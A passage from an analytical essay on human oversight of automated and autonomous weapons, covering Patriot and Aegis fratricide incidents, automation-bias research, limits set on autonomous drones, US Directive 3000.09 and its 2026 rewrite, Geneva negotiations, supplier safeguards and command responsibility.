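The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found three shortcomings. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises. Patriot, warships and radar aircraft didn't share a common picture of the sky. Patriot also operated largely automatically, with crews taught to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack much better than the war it was used in.

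Patriot had done well against missiles. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. The danger to aircraft came largely from how far their sorties outnumbered the missiles.

If Patriot attacks M real missiles and F friendly aircraft, the share of its attacks that are mistaken is

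F / (F + M).

Patriot mistakenly attacked two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But it attacked only nine missiles, so 2 of its 11 attacks, or 18 per cent, were mistakes. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles that month and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2 per cent.

This is only a rough calculation, since many sorties never went near a battery, but it shows how a crew could have been told something true about Patriot's reliability and drawn the wrong conclusion. To judge how far to believe a warning, they needed to know how many friendly aircraft would be flying for every enemy missile. A crew could reasonably have trusted a warning almost completely in the war Patriot's designers had prepared for, but not in this one.

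A second check could have helped a good deal. Suppose that before firing, the crew consulted someone with a wider view of the sky, who caught nine out of ten false warnings and wrongly rejected one real missile in a hundred. The expected number of friendly aircraft attacked would fall from 2 to 0.2, and the crew would still engage about 8.9 of the nine missiles on average. About 2 per cent of engagements would then be mistaken. But the check has to use different information, because a colleague looking at the same symbol on the same screen would approve nearly all the mistakes.

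The Board called for more operator oversight and control. Hawley had reached a similar view of the training. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, and says that a member of the 2003 investigation told him his old paper had predicted everything. His account presents him as having been right all along, which would be a reason for caution if he were the only source, but the British inquiry and the Board also found that the crews had been taught to trust the system.

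Hawley doubts that putting a person at the controls is a solution. In his experience, people are very bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. After the shootdowns, a general asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley also warns against trusting the machine too little, because a crew that insisted on supervising every engagement could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack.

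The immediate response to the second shootdown went to that other extreme. The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence. The batteries then needed specific permission for each shot, although a ballistic missile often wouldn't leave enough time to get it. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the rule would have done.

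Patriot is difficult to use as evidence about familiarity because the Army had far more experience with the system than the soldiers operating it. The Army had used Patriot for 19 years, including in a war that it regarded as a triumph, but its crews rotated out before they became truly proficient. They inherited the system's reputation without learning much about its weaknesses. The case supports the claim that people need to understand a system before they trust it, but it can't show that a crew with that understanding would have done better.

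### Writing the rules beforehand

The same problem of speed arises with the US Navy's Aegis system. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes how a ship's captain uses rules called doctrine statements to decide in advance when Aegis may fire automatically. The captain and crew rehearse the statements before relying on them. A statement might permit automatic fire only at fast, low objects approaching from a hostile coast.

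The person responsible for the shot has helped to choose the assumptions behind it, which is an advantage over Patriot in 2003, when the crew in Kuwait used criteria that somebody else had written for use worldwide. A captain who has argued with the crew over whether a rule should cover objects at 5,000 feet or only below 1,000 knows what the limit is and why it was set there.

The captain also does this thinking in advance. If understanding Aegis only helped during the last minute before firing, boredom or panic would keep the captain from using much of it. Writing a rule lets the captain use that understanding while calm, and the rule still applies later, when the crew may be less alert. Doctrine statements can still interact in unforeseen ways, as Montgomery's account of Aegis showed.

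Aegis crews can make this kind of error too. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet after its crew had ejected, and the other passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile, of the kind the Houthis in Yemen had been firing at the fleet.

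The captain decided to shoot; the missile wasn't fired automatically by a rule. But as with the Tornado, the ship had lost the signals that would have identified the aircraft as friendly. Its IFF equipment had been failing intermittently for weeks. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had to reduce its radar coverage for a helicopter landing until shortly before it fired, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble. Observers on the Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

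Several sailors told investigators that the IFF equipment often failed. Yet those on watch didn't know it was failing at that moment, and the investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that it and Link 16 were working. Their general knowledge of the fault didn't help them because nobody had connected it to what was on their screen. A crew can learn from a list of decision assumptions that an aircraft may look like an enemy when its signal doesn't register, but they also need to know whether the equipment that receives the signal is working during their watch.

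They had not had much useful practice together either. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the carrier's group. One official in the group complained that joint training had lasted two days and consisted of working down a list. When something didn't work, they had to move to the next item without trying another way. Such training gives a crew hours with the equipment but leaves out the part that would teach them most about how it fails.

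No crew could have learned everything about the fault from its own ship. Navy officials told The War Zone that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis. A captain could have blamed one ship's odd readings on a bad cable. Somebody would have had to compare reports from many ships to recognise a common fault.

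### When the crew should have trusted the machine

A different kind of failure led to the best-known Aegis disaster, in July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf with 290 people on board. Wills, a naval expert interviewed by the American Homefront Project (2025), says the people watching the display thought they were looking at an F-14 fighter descending to attack their ship. He concludes that what appears on a screen can be deceptive.

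That explanation puts too much blame on the screen. The Navy's 1988 investigation found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, but some of the crew reported it as descending. They were already fighting Iranian gunboats and expected an air attack, and under that pressure they interpreted the readings to fit what they expected.

Telling the crew of the Vincennes to be more sceptical of Aegis might therefore have made things worse, because they would have done better to believe its altitude readings. The Patriot crew should have been more doubtful of the label "anti-radiation missile". Familiarity should help people tell these cases apart, which requires knowing which outputs a system measures and which it infers. Radar measures an aircraft's position and can track changes in its height quite directly, but classifying it as a missile requires many more assumptions.

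The Vincennes incident also weakens the case for relying on human judgement as the safeguard. People make decision assumptions too, such as "an aircraft coming towards us during a battle is attacking", and can't always set them aside when the evidence changes. Machines can help here because the stress of battle doesn't affect them. An alarm that sounded when a crew member reported a descent while the radar recorded a climb might have helped more than another hour of training.

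### What happens when people know more about AI

Shootdowns are rare, and each has so many causes that it's hard to say how far better knowledge would have helped. Experiments can vary one thing at a time. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI. They were studying automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

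People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they have.

If soldiers follow the same pattern, a one-day introduction to AI could be worse than none, because it might remove a recruit's suspicion of the machine without teaching the recruit when to be suspicious. But Horowitz and Kahn could randomly assign only the advice, not people's background in AI. People who know a lot about AI may also be better educated or more confident in their own judgement, which could explain part of the pattern.

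They also measured a background in AI generally, which is different from familiarity with a particular system. An operator who left school at 16 may know that a particular drone reports an empty bridge when smoke covers its camera, while someone who understands how neural networks learn may not. A better test of the argument for familiarity would teach one group the assumptions behind a system's decisions, give another group the same number of hours using it, and compare how each group performed when an assumption failed.

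US officers have mostly argued for education without testing what kind works. McLamb (2020), in the U.S. Army's list of officers' papers, wants operators to be rigorously taught about the biases, data gaps and vulnerabilities of their algorithms. Taylor (2025) wants troops to learn about trust between people and machines before they use AI in operations, and warns that too much trust in an untested system could lead to friendly fire. McLamb's proposal is closer to what the Patriot crews lacked, because a general lesson about trust would not have told them that a descending jet could look like a missile.

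Pilots are now working out what it means to be familiar with aircraft that make some of their own decisions. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) describes flight-testing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed planes designed to work alongside crewed fighters. A single keystroke changed Search's job from flying to something more like handling a dog. Test pilots instinctively stop when a machine does something unexpected, but with these aircraft the unexpected behaviour might be useful.

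This is one pilot's account rather than an experiment, but it describes a problem that the air defence cases don't. A Patriot operator who knew the rules could treat a surprise as a sign that something had gone wrong. If an autonomous aircraft takes an unplanned turn, it may have found a better route or mistaken a cloud for a mountain, and the two could look the same from the cockpit. The pilot needs either to know enough about how the aircraft chooses routes to tell them apart, or to have agreed beforehand which surprises are acceptable.

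### Does long experience make people careless?

The strongest evidence against relying on familiarity comes from research on complacency, which here means checking a system too little because it usually works. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed studies of people supervising automated systems. They found complacency in both experts and novices, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, and practice alone did not cure it. They reached a similar conclusion about automation bias, which training and instructions did not prevent.

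Experience can mislead an operator about rare failures, just as a commander can learn little from fifty quiet exercises about a lieutenant's chance of a rare disaster. If a system errs as rarely as Patriot did, about once in 20,000 sorties, an operator who knows it can fail could still spend a whole career without seeing an error.

An instructor can change those odds by making the system fail on purpose. If one training run in ten contains a failure, a trainee has about an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one in 20 runs. A trainee can therefore learn something from 20 carefully chosen runs that they might not learn from years of ordinary use. Hawley recommends training on "tough cases" and criticises the rote drills that Patriot crews performed before 2003. He also wants trust to grow gradually from experience and to remain specific to each situation.

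Experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey review give this some support. People who had encountered an aid's mistakes during training checked its advice more thoroughly than people who had only been warned about them, though some of those who had encountered mistakes still followed wrong advice.

Complacency affects both what people believe and what they pay attention to. Learning a system's assumptions can correct a belief such as "Patriot is always right", but it can't keep an operator watching the screen through a quiet night. An operator may know that a drone can't see through smoke and still miss the smoke because another drone has just crashed. Supervising automation can also weaken the skills needed to take over from it. Hawley explains that operators with less to do interact less with the system, so they become slower to notice something odd and to respond.

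Knowing a system's decision assumptions partly avoids the complacency problem, depending on how people use that knowledge. It offers limited protection if the operator has to remember the right fact in the critical minute. The British inquiry's follow-up to the Tornado loss shows a better use. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that a cockpit warning go on whenever the equipment failed for any reason. These measures apply the knowledge that a silent transponder can make a jet look like a missile, so that a tired pilot doesn't have to keep it in mind.

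The Army's experience since 2003 is less encouraging. The Army has taught Patriot crews that the system can be wrong and how to query its classifications, and it has increased oversight of decisions to fire. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer and that soldiers still moved on before becoming proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when crews met situations they hadn't trained for. He concluded that an inadequately trained crew effectively makes an automated system fully automatic. He was also no longer sure what would count as adequate training for supervising such a system.

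### How much of this applies to learned systems?

Engineers had programmed Patriot's criteria into it as rules, so investigators could look them up, see that they were too broad and recommend changing them. If a learned classifier mistakes a descending jet for a missile, there may be no equivalent rule to correct. Engineers can retrain it on more pictures of descending jets, but this might alter how it classifies something else.

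Hawley objects to the view that better technology makes the old lessons irrelevant, and on the human side he seems right. A crew can get bored watching a neural network as easily as a rule-based system, and a successful war can give either too good a reputation. The calculation with nine missiles and 41,000 sorties also doesn't depend on how the computer classifies objects. If hostile targets are rare, even a very accurate learned system can produce a worrying share of false alarms.

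His account of the machines is more dated. He described algorithms as working in a black-and-white world with little capacity for ambiguity. That was a fair description of Patriot's rules, but many learned systems produce graded scores and can combine several kinds of information. A modern classifier might have detected that the supposed missile was following a published return route to a friendly base, and so might have saved the Tornado. But it might also have learned to treat anything on such a route as friendly, which an enemy could exploit by sending a missile along one.

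Air defence is also an unusually narrow task. A Patriot crew has to judge what an object is and whether to shoot it, and it is fairly clear what each kind of mistake means. A robot vehicle that patrols a town, chooses its own route and decides what to report can go wrong in many more ways, so its operators will need to be familiar with many more functions.

Commanders could still borrow the idea of doctrine statements for such systems. The rules around a learned component can remain simple enough to read and rehearse, even if nobody can fully explain the component itself. A captain might allow automatic fire only when a learned classifier identifies an object as a missile and the object is travelling faster than any friendly aircraft in the area. If the classifier mistook a returning jet for a missile, the speed rule would stop the shot. The rule would also stop the ship from firing automatically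 at a slow cruise missile, so the captain would need to know which missiles the enemy had before choosing it.

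## What limits are set on autonomous systems, and who answers for what they do?

The captain's speed rule limits what a machine may attack. Commanders can also limit where and for how long it operates, how much force it uses and which decisions it must leave to a person. They need a way to stop it as well. How tight these limits should be depends mostly on who else is nearby.

### One order, given twice

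Suppose a brigade is withdrawing and needs until noon to get its vehicles away. Its commander has an autonomous weapon system of six armed drones that can find and attack targets without anyone's approval. In one case, the brigade is leaving an island by ship, and the enemy would have to cross a strait to reach it. The navy has closed the strait to shipping, and patrols have found no civilian boats there. In the other, the brigade is pulling back through the river town, where several thousand people are still at home.

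Both orders have the same purpose, which is to keep the enemy from crossing the water before 1200. The limits are different:

| Limit | The strait | The town |
|---|---|---|
| Area | a box 20 kilometres long, marked on the chart | the bridge and the 300 metres of road before it |
| Duration | 40 minutes at a time, renewable until 1200 | ten minutes at a time, when scouts report armour approaching |
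| Target type | any vessel over 15 metres long that is heading for the island | tanks and other tracked armoured vehicles |
| Permitted force | any warhead the drones carry | the smallest warhead that will stop a tank, and none within 100 metres of the school |
| Decisions kept for a person | extending the area or the time | extending the area or the time, and every attack |
| Stopping | recall by radio; without contact, stop when the current period ends | recall by radio; without contact, hold fire and fly home |

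The area limit protects civilians better at sea, where the commander can draw a line that separates the drones from all of them. In the town, there are civilians on both sides of any line.

The 40 minutes are based on how soon a civilian boat could reach the box. Suppose aircraft watch a belt of sea 20 nautical miles wide around it. A fishing boat at 10 knots needs two hours to cross the belt, and a motor yacht at 30 knots needs 40 minutes. If the belt is clear at 0600, no civilian boat should reach the box before 0640, and the commander can renew the permission at that point if the belt is still clear. In the town, a check can be out of date within seconds because somebody can step out of a doorway.

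The time limit in the town mainly reduces the number of chances to misidentify a vehicle. Suppose 400 civilian vehicles an hour cross the bridge as families leave, and the drones mistake one in 500 for a tank. Between 0600 and 1200 they would see 2,400 vehicles and make about 4.8 mistakes. In three ten-minute periods they would see 200 and make about 0.4. An operator who caught nine out of ten mistakes would reduce that to 0.04, provided the operator still checked each target before approving it.

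"Over 15 metres and heading for the island" is a crude description of a landing craft, but it is good enough where there is nothing else to hit. It still needs an exception for hospital ships, which the law of war protects. In the town, the commander has excluded lorries because a lorry full of soldiers can look the same as one full of families. Some enemy lorries may therefore get across, and the platoon will have to deal with them.

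A large warhead in the strait throws most of its fragments into the water, but in a street it could bring down the front of a house. If the small warhead won't stop a tank, the drone has to report back. The commander then decides whether the military gain justifies the likely harm to civilians, which depends on how much that tank threatens the withdrawal, something the drone's camera can't show.

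The enemy may jam the radio, so neither order relies on radio recall alone. At sea, the permission expires on a timer that works without radio, and the reasons for granting it still hold until the current period ends. In the town, a drone that loses contact cannot get approval to attack. The sea order is close to what Hepworth and colleagues call meaningful human command, while the town order is much closer to direct control.

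### What a limit by area leaves open

In July 2026 a drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. People reportedly chose the place and the drone chose what to hit there. Such reports call for some caution. Anews, a Turkish news site, points out that public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

If the report is right, nobody decided whether the drone should hit a fuel tanker or the family car at the next pump, only that the petrol station was a target. Military and civilian vehicles can stand a few metres apart at a petrol station, so confining the drone's attacks to that area excludes very few of the objects it should not hit. A limit by area works well only where nearly everything inside the area is a lawful target.

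Naming the target does not always make clear what a weapon may attack. US policy treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, even inside the area the commander set.

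The longer the delay, the more other vehicles the swarm will come across, and the harder it is to predict from the operator's original choice what the swarm will hit. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 2.5 kilometres of its starting point after five minutes, an area of about 20 square kilometres. After 20 minutes it can be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres.

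### What US policy requires

The Pentagon's rules for such weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. Designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The appropriate level varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon, according to a 2018 US government paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon and determine that its use will be lawful, but need not control it by hand. Both the sea order and the town order could meet this standard, although nobody approves the individual attacks in the strait.

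Even officials have misread the US directive on autonomous weapons. In 2021 a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that policy required a person to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". In 2026 a defence official similarly claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". US policy does not prohibit weapons that engage targets with nobody in the loop, according to the Congressional Research Service. Just Security, however, reads the directive as not currently authorising offensive weapons of that kind, and knows of no report that the United States has deployed any. The misreading could be dangerous, because an officer who believes that someone will check every shot may neglect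 the limits that matter when nobody does.

The directive requires testers to establish, before the forces field a weapon, that it works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon also has to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it has to stop or ask the operator. A drone chasing a landing craft out of the box in the strait would have to break off at the edge, or ask permission to continue if the radio worked. If the system changes, for example through machine learning, testers have to test it again. The directive also requires training and doctrine that let commanders understand the system's capabilities and limitations in realistic conditions, which comes close to requiring familiarity.

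In addition to the ordinary weapons review, three senior officials must approve a weapon covered by the directive before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this senior-level review for "urgent military need". Such a need is most likely to arise in a war, so the least-reviewed weapons may be the ones that troops use first. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver.

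The directive exempts cyber weapons, mines, unguided and manually guided munitions, unarmed platforms and anything else that isn't a weapon system. The unarmed patrol drone at the river would be exempt, although a false report from it could cause artillery to fire on a friendly vehicle. Software that suggests targets raises the same problem on a larger scale. In the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, the US military used an Anthropic chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets, according to the Washington Post. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

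Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly the Pentagon applies its own rules. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that officials declined to discuss which weapons had gone or would go through the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the directive showed that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. Congress has since demanded yearly reports through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed.

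### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the update should ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command". The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals who exercise authority, which leaves little room for including a machine, though Nichols took the word "respect" to imply that AI agents have discretion.

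The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and correct it as needed. A drone does not meet this requirement while jamming cuts it off from its operators. Applied strictly, the requirement would rule out some of the weapons armies most want for use under jamming. The Pentagon may decide that limits set before launch are enough to meet it.

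The deadline fell on 3 September. The new directive was still not public on 27 September, according to Segye Ilbo's *AI 무기 전장 확산 속 국제 규범 '난항'…11월 후속 논의*, a South Korean newspaper article that draws on the Washington Post. It seems not to have been published by early December either. The Pentagon could have issued it without publishing it, though by law it must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days.

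Congress may write some of the policy into law. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military plans attacks with AI, but it doesn't specify what that judgement would look like, according to NOTUS. The bill would also turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told NOTUS he was not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like a law that keeps people central to decisions about force.

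On 30 September, while the rewrite was under way, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that planners want it to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 and will propose its first commander by 7 January. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorisation in law. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues instead that the president can create one under existing law, although some of the planned budget and buying powers may need legislation.

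The command's approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly. It contains nothing about limits on their use, so the officers who employ the systems will presumably still set those limits. The command could still affect how well those officers know their systems. Its planners' early tasks include directing the services on career fields for robotics, which might keep operators with one kind of system longer than Patriot crews stayed with theirs.

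### The talks in Geneva

Existing law applies to autonomous weapons. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. Since 2014 governments have discussed adding specific rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus.

In early September 2026, American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours in closed session editing draft global rules on AI weapons. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, relaying the Washington Post, reports that they removed a requirement for the weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a clause on ethical considerations, and a provision for a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. This account comes from three unnamed people, and neither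 government answered the Post's questions. The Post observed that the deleted provisions resemble parts of the Pentagon's own directive. A government can want predictable weapons without wanting to promise them to other countries, since it can waive its own directive more easily than it can get out of a treaty.

At a conference in November, the treaty's members renewed their group of experts' mandate for 2027 and 2028. Anews reports that the group will recommend in 2028 whether the new instrument should be legally binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. Because the convention works by consensus, that majority could not settle the matter.

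### Can the supplier set limits as well?

The Pentagon wants suppliers to agree to "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance in the United States. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented coercive actions. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* adds that Anthropic was blacklisted as a supply chain risk.

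NSPM-11 backs the Pentagon's position. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. In its introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz, the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, says people largely see this last clause as a response to Anthropic.

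A limit written into a supplier's contract may be inconvenient, but a commander knows about it in advance and can plan around it. No commander can plan around a company that might switch a system off during an attack. The argument against contractual limits is that an elected government, rather than a company, should decide which lawful uses are acceptable. The argument for them is that a lawful use may still be more than a model can do reliably, and the maker may be the first to know. A government is free to override the maker's warning, but if the system failed, it would find it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen the failure.

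### Why responsibility stays with people

Commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. If they could delegate both, they could escape blame for any risky decision by handing it to a subordinate, and would have less reason to choose the subordinate and the limits with care.

The defence official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility for the lawful use of AI with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. In the town, that includes the operator who approved the attack, the commander who set the limits, the headquarters that supplied the drones, and the senior officials who either approved the weapon or waived its review. Each can blame someone else unless the order records who decided what. NSPM-11 doesn't settle which of them is responsible, because its clause on commanders remaining "responsible and accountable" is about free speech, surveillance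 and privacy.

An army can remove a commander after a bad result without proving a crime, whereas a criminal court has to find fault. Command responsibility is the legal doctrine under which commanders can be guilty of crimes that their subordinates committed without orders. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, it applies to military commanders who knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that forces under their effective control were committing crimes or about to. They must also have failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish those crimes. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions is worded more narrowly. It requires that the commander knew, or had information that should have led to that conclusion. (The United States is party to neither treaty, though it accepts the doctrine.)

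If commanders answer only for information they had, an officer who never asks how a drone behaves in smoke may be safer from prosecution than one who asks. A "should have known" standard removes that advantage, and a rule requiring commanders to be trained on a system's limitations makes ignorance harder to excuse.

Command responsibility is still hard to apply to machines because it assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a drone has no intentions and can't be guilty of one. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the doctrine could apply to the commander who approved the attack on the tanks if the swarm then broke the law of war. A prosecutor might have more success asking whether the commander's own decision to launch was lawful, given what was known about the weapon and the place.

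The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that the more a machine makes its own choices, the less its commander can predict or control them, and that at some point it becomes unfair to blame the commander for what it does. The cuts to the Geneva draft would strengthen his case, because a commander can foresee less about a weapon that nobody is required to make predictable.

People can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular event. A commander who knows that the drones mistake one civilian vehicle in 500 for a tank, and lets them attack unsupervised while 2,400 civilian vehicles drive past, can expect about five mistakes. Being unable to predict which vehicles the drones would attack does not excuse the commander.

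Responsibility is harder to assign when a fault is rare. Suppose a hidden fault leads a drone to attack civilians on one flight in 10,000, and no affordable test would have found it. A commander who launches one drone could hardly have foreseen the attack. But over 20,000 flights, the chance of at least one such attack is about 86 per cent. The officials who approve the whole fleet know that their tests can't rule out a fault this rare, so they are better placed to answer for the attack than the commander who happened to launch that flight.

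What a commander should have known also depends on whether anyone collects other units' reports of mistakes. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed ten officials on ten of the Pentagon's 300-odd AI projects. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But where nobody monitors a system, the next commander can truthfully say they had no warning, and the fault lies with whoever left out the monitoring.

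Some deaths will still be no individual's fault. Sparrow concluded that any use of such weapons in war would be unethical. A narrower conclusion also follows from his argument, that they should be used only where an unforeseeable mistake is unlikely to harm a civilian. That would permit the order for the strait as long as the belt of sea around it stayed clear, and would still require an operator to approve every attack in the town.

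## What happens when commanders hold on too tightly?

In the town, a person has to approve every attack, which takes time. While the operator studies one vehicle, another may cross the bridge. Commanders cause similar delays whenever they keep a decision that a human subordinate closer to the events could have made sooner.

The delegation model left out the effect of delay. With a drone feed, the commander's expected loss from choosing the spot for the roadblock was 4, against 5 for a poorly trained lieutenant, assuming the commander decides at once. Suppose the situation on the road changes so fast that each minute of delay adds 1 to the expected loss. If the commander takes two minutes over each decision, the loss rises to 6, and the lieutenant should choose. If three lieutenants ask at the same moment, the third waits six minutes for an answer, and the expected loss on that decision is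 10.

Other problems build up more slowly. A lieutenant who has to ask about every move has little reason to work out his own answer, and after a few months he may wait for instructions even when he is free to act. Meanwhile, a commander who is placing roadblocks isn't deciding where the brigade will need its reserve tomorrow, and no lieutenant can make that decision instead.

### Helicopters over Vietnam

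Before the 1960s, American officers in the field used the radio mainly to report progress, according to StrategyPage's *The Lessons Of Vietnam Forgotten* (2016). In Vietnam, the White House could telephone an infantry battalion commander in the bush. His brigade, division and corps commanders might also be circling above in helicopters, watching the same fight and giving him advice or orders.

A general in a helicopter can see some useful things, such as a road the enemy might escape by, and he can get artillery from other units. But he can't see much through trees, and the battalion commander on the ground has to stop what he is doing to talk to him. If three superiors each call every ten minutes and each call lasts two minutes, the battalion commander spends six minutes in every ten talking to them.

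StrategyPage reports that the men on the ground disliked senior officers' meddling, but its short account doesn't mention any battle that went wrong because of it. The account is better evidence that the meddling happened than of how much harm it did.

### Screens in Lebanon

Israel's war against Hizballah in the summer of 2006 provides more evidence. Afterwards, both the chief of staff, Dan Halutz, and a former deputy chief, Matan Vilnai, said that senior commanders had tended to run the battle from headquarters in the rear and had relied too much on technology. *The Israel defense forces in the Second Lebanon War* (2008) lists three divisions with headquarters like this. Vilnai said, "You can run McDonald's using plasma screens, not a battle." Halutz admitted that fighting over the screens "may have changed the focus of our command".

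The screens often lacked the information the troops most needed. The army hadn't finished digitising its ground forces, and intelligence was often missing, out of date or slow to reach the soldiers. Some units were surprised by advanced anti-tank missiles.

Israeli army investigators found commanders who had relied on sensor feeds instead of going forward to look at critical points, and "plasma" became a term of derision in Israel, according to *Tech Terrible for Israeli Ops?* (2006), which summarises reporting by Barbara Opall-Rome of Defense News. The commander of 162 Division crossed the border only twice, both times briefly. Two of his brigades were involved in a blunder that killed 12 soldiers, though the article leaves open whether his style of command or bad luck was to blame.

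The Winograd Commission, the official Israeli inquiry, also criticised brigade and division commanders who stayed inside Israel and exercised "long distance" command. The Jerusalem Post's *Soldiers fought bravely, in cause of a 'mistaken conception'* reports that the commission objected because it believed soldiers fight with more determination when their commanders share the danger. The complaint about screens comes from the generals and the press; the official English summary by the Winograd Commission (2008) doesn't mention screens.

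The changing orders in Lebanon are better evidence of excessive control than commanders' distance from the front, since a commander far to the rear can still leave subordinates alone. The commission found that at the town of Bint Jbail, commanders at every level changed orders even after the troops were in combat, which made it harder for field commanders to understand what they were supposed to achieve. Retired generals told The Washington Times (2006) much the same about the ground war as a whole, in which the army sent units in and then immediately pulled them out.

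Elazar Stern, the general in charge of army manpower, said that every casualty was reported to the chief of staff, and that in one case a single casualty stopped an entire battle. He said that a field commander who keeps hearing "don't do this or don't do that" from above is bound to be influenced by it.

Remote command was one of many problems. Years of policing the occupied territories had left the army out of practice at larger battles, reservists lacked training and equipment, and Halutz had expected to rely mainly on air power. For weeks, the government also failed to choose between a short air campaign and a large ground attack. Hizballah's decentralised command stayed intact throughout, despite many Israeli attempts to paralyse it.

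### The tactical general

*Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) describes a four-star general who proudly recalled watching live drone video of a compound for two hours. Once he was satisfied that insurgents were using it, he ordered the strike and even chose the size of the bomb. Singer calls such officers "tactical generals" because they use technology to make decisions once left to people several ranks below them.

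The general wanted to check for himself because he would have to answer for a mistake. Singer asks who was doing the general's job in the meantime. A captain could have chosen the bomb, but couldn't have taken over the strategic questions the general put aside to choose it.

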